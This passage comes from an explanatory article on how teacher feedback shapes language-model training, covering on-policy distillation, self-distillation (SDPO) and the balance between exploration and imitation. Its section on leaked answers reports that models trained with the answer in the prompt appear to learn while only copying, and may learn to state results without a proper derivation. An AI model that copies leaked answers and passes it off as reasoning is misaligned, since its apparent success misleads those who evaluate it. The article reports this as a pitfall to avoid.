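The teachers were more helpful on incorrect responses in every row, although the difference in the last row could be due to chance. This makes sense, since a student already on the way to a correct answer has little to gain from the teacher's approach. All the scores are very low. Much of what a teacher passes on is style, such as a preference for "four" over "4", which has no effect on whether the answer is right.

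A stronger teacher or a fuller solution wasn't always better. When each student acted as its own teacher, using a summary of a correct solution instead of the full solution nearly doubled the larger student's score but slightly lowered the smaller student's. Armandpour and colleagues suggest that feedback helps only if the student can follow it.

If teachers help mainly with failures, developers can save money by asking only about those. In *Spend Teacher Tokens Where They Matter*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) had a student write four responses to each mathematics problem. If some were right and some wrong, they sent the teacher one of the wrong ones, chosen by its length and by how far the student's hidden states had moved from those of a correct response. Compared with ordinary on-policy distillation, the teacher read only 3.5% to 5% as many tokens across three teacher-student pairs,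 and average accuracy stayed within 0.1 points. But the method skips any problem on which all four responses fail, and scores don't help with those problems either.

### Leaked answers

Feedback that contains the answer can make a model appear to learn when it is only copying. In *LANPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) put the correct answer to each training problem in the prompt during reinforcement learning. Training accuracy rose sharply, but on test problems, where the model had no answer to copy, it did no better than with plain GRPO.

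SDPO avoids the most direct form of this, because the student writes its program before it is shown a solution, and training changes its behaviour without the solution in the prompt. The risk is greater with rewritten answers. If a critic's comment gives away the result, the second answer may state it without a proper derivation, and the model then learns to do the same. In their mathematics experiments, Wang and colleagues told the judge, which had access to the answer, not to reveal any specifics of the solution in its hints.

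Li and colleagues use written guidance only to influence what the model tries next, while ordinary rewards determine what training reinforces. The model either criticises its earlier attempts, without being told whether they were correct, or reads general lessons from similar problems. With a 14-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems rose from 62.3% with GRPO to 64.0% with self-criticism and 64.9% with lessons from other problems. Using both gave only 62.9%.

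### What the learner still has to try

A learner with a perfect teacher doesn't need to explore. It acts only so that the teacher can comment on the situations it will really face, and it reaches those situations by sampling its own actions.

The distillation loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so a student that learns perfectly copies the teacher's flaws and performs only as well as the teacher. Suppose the teacher uses method A on 95% of problems of a certain kind and method B on the other 5%, and that A works in 70% of cases and B in 90%. A perfect copy of this teacher succeeds 71% of the time, and it can't learn from the teacher's probabilities that B is the better method.

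Scores can correct this. If the student maximises its reward minus a penalty of strength β = 0.05 for drifting from the teacher, the best policy uses B 74% of the time and succeeds in 85% of cases. But the student has to find out that B is better, and while it imitates the teacher, it tries B only once in 20 attempts. It therefore faces the bandit problem again, starting with the teacher's probabilities of choosing each option.

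A model that teaches itself has no better policy to copy, so its only advantage as a teacher is the feedback it has read. That feedback may show which part of a failed program is suspect, but not how to write a correct one. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on very hard programming problems, for which the starting model's pass@64 was below 3%. They trained the model on one problem at a time, using the error messages from its failed attempts. On most of their hard problems, the model had never succeeded when it simply read the feedback on one attempt and tried again.

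Repeating the process worked better. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53% of runs on the nine very hard problems, compared with 42% for sampling from the unchanged model and 36% for a long conversation in which the model kept seeing earlier feedback. These percentages exclude problems that no method solved, so they would be lower for hard problems in general. SDPO was the only method to solve one of the problems, which took it 321 attempts. With scores alone, training could not have begun until the first success.

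The feedback can also narrow the search. The self-teacher was more likely to repeat itself when the prompt for rereading included the failed program as well as the error message and a successful program. When it then wrote a new program, the environment returned the same output as before in 30% of cases, compared with 10% without the failed program in the prompt. The student that learned from the self-teacher shown the failed program also had lower entropy and lower accuracy, 44.5% instead of 48.3%.

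An error message describes only the program that the model ran. The model may infer from a division by zero that several similar programs would also fail, and so not try them. But it still has to write and run a program that takes a quite different approach to find out whether that approach would work.
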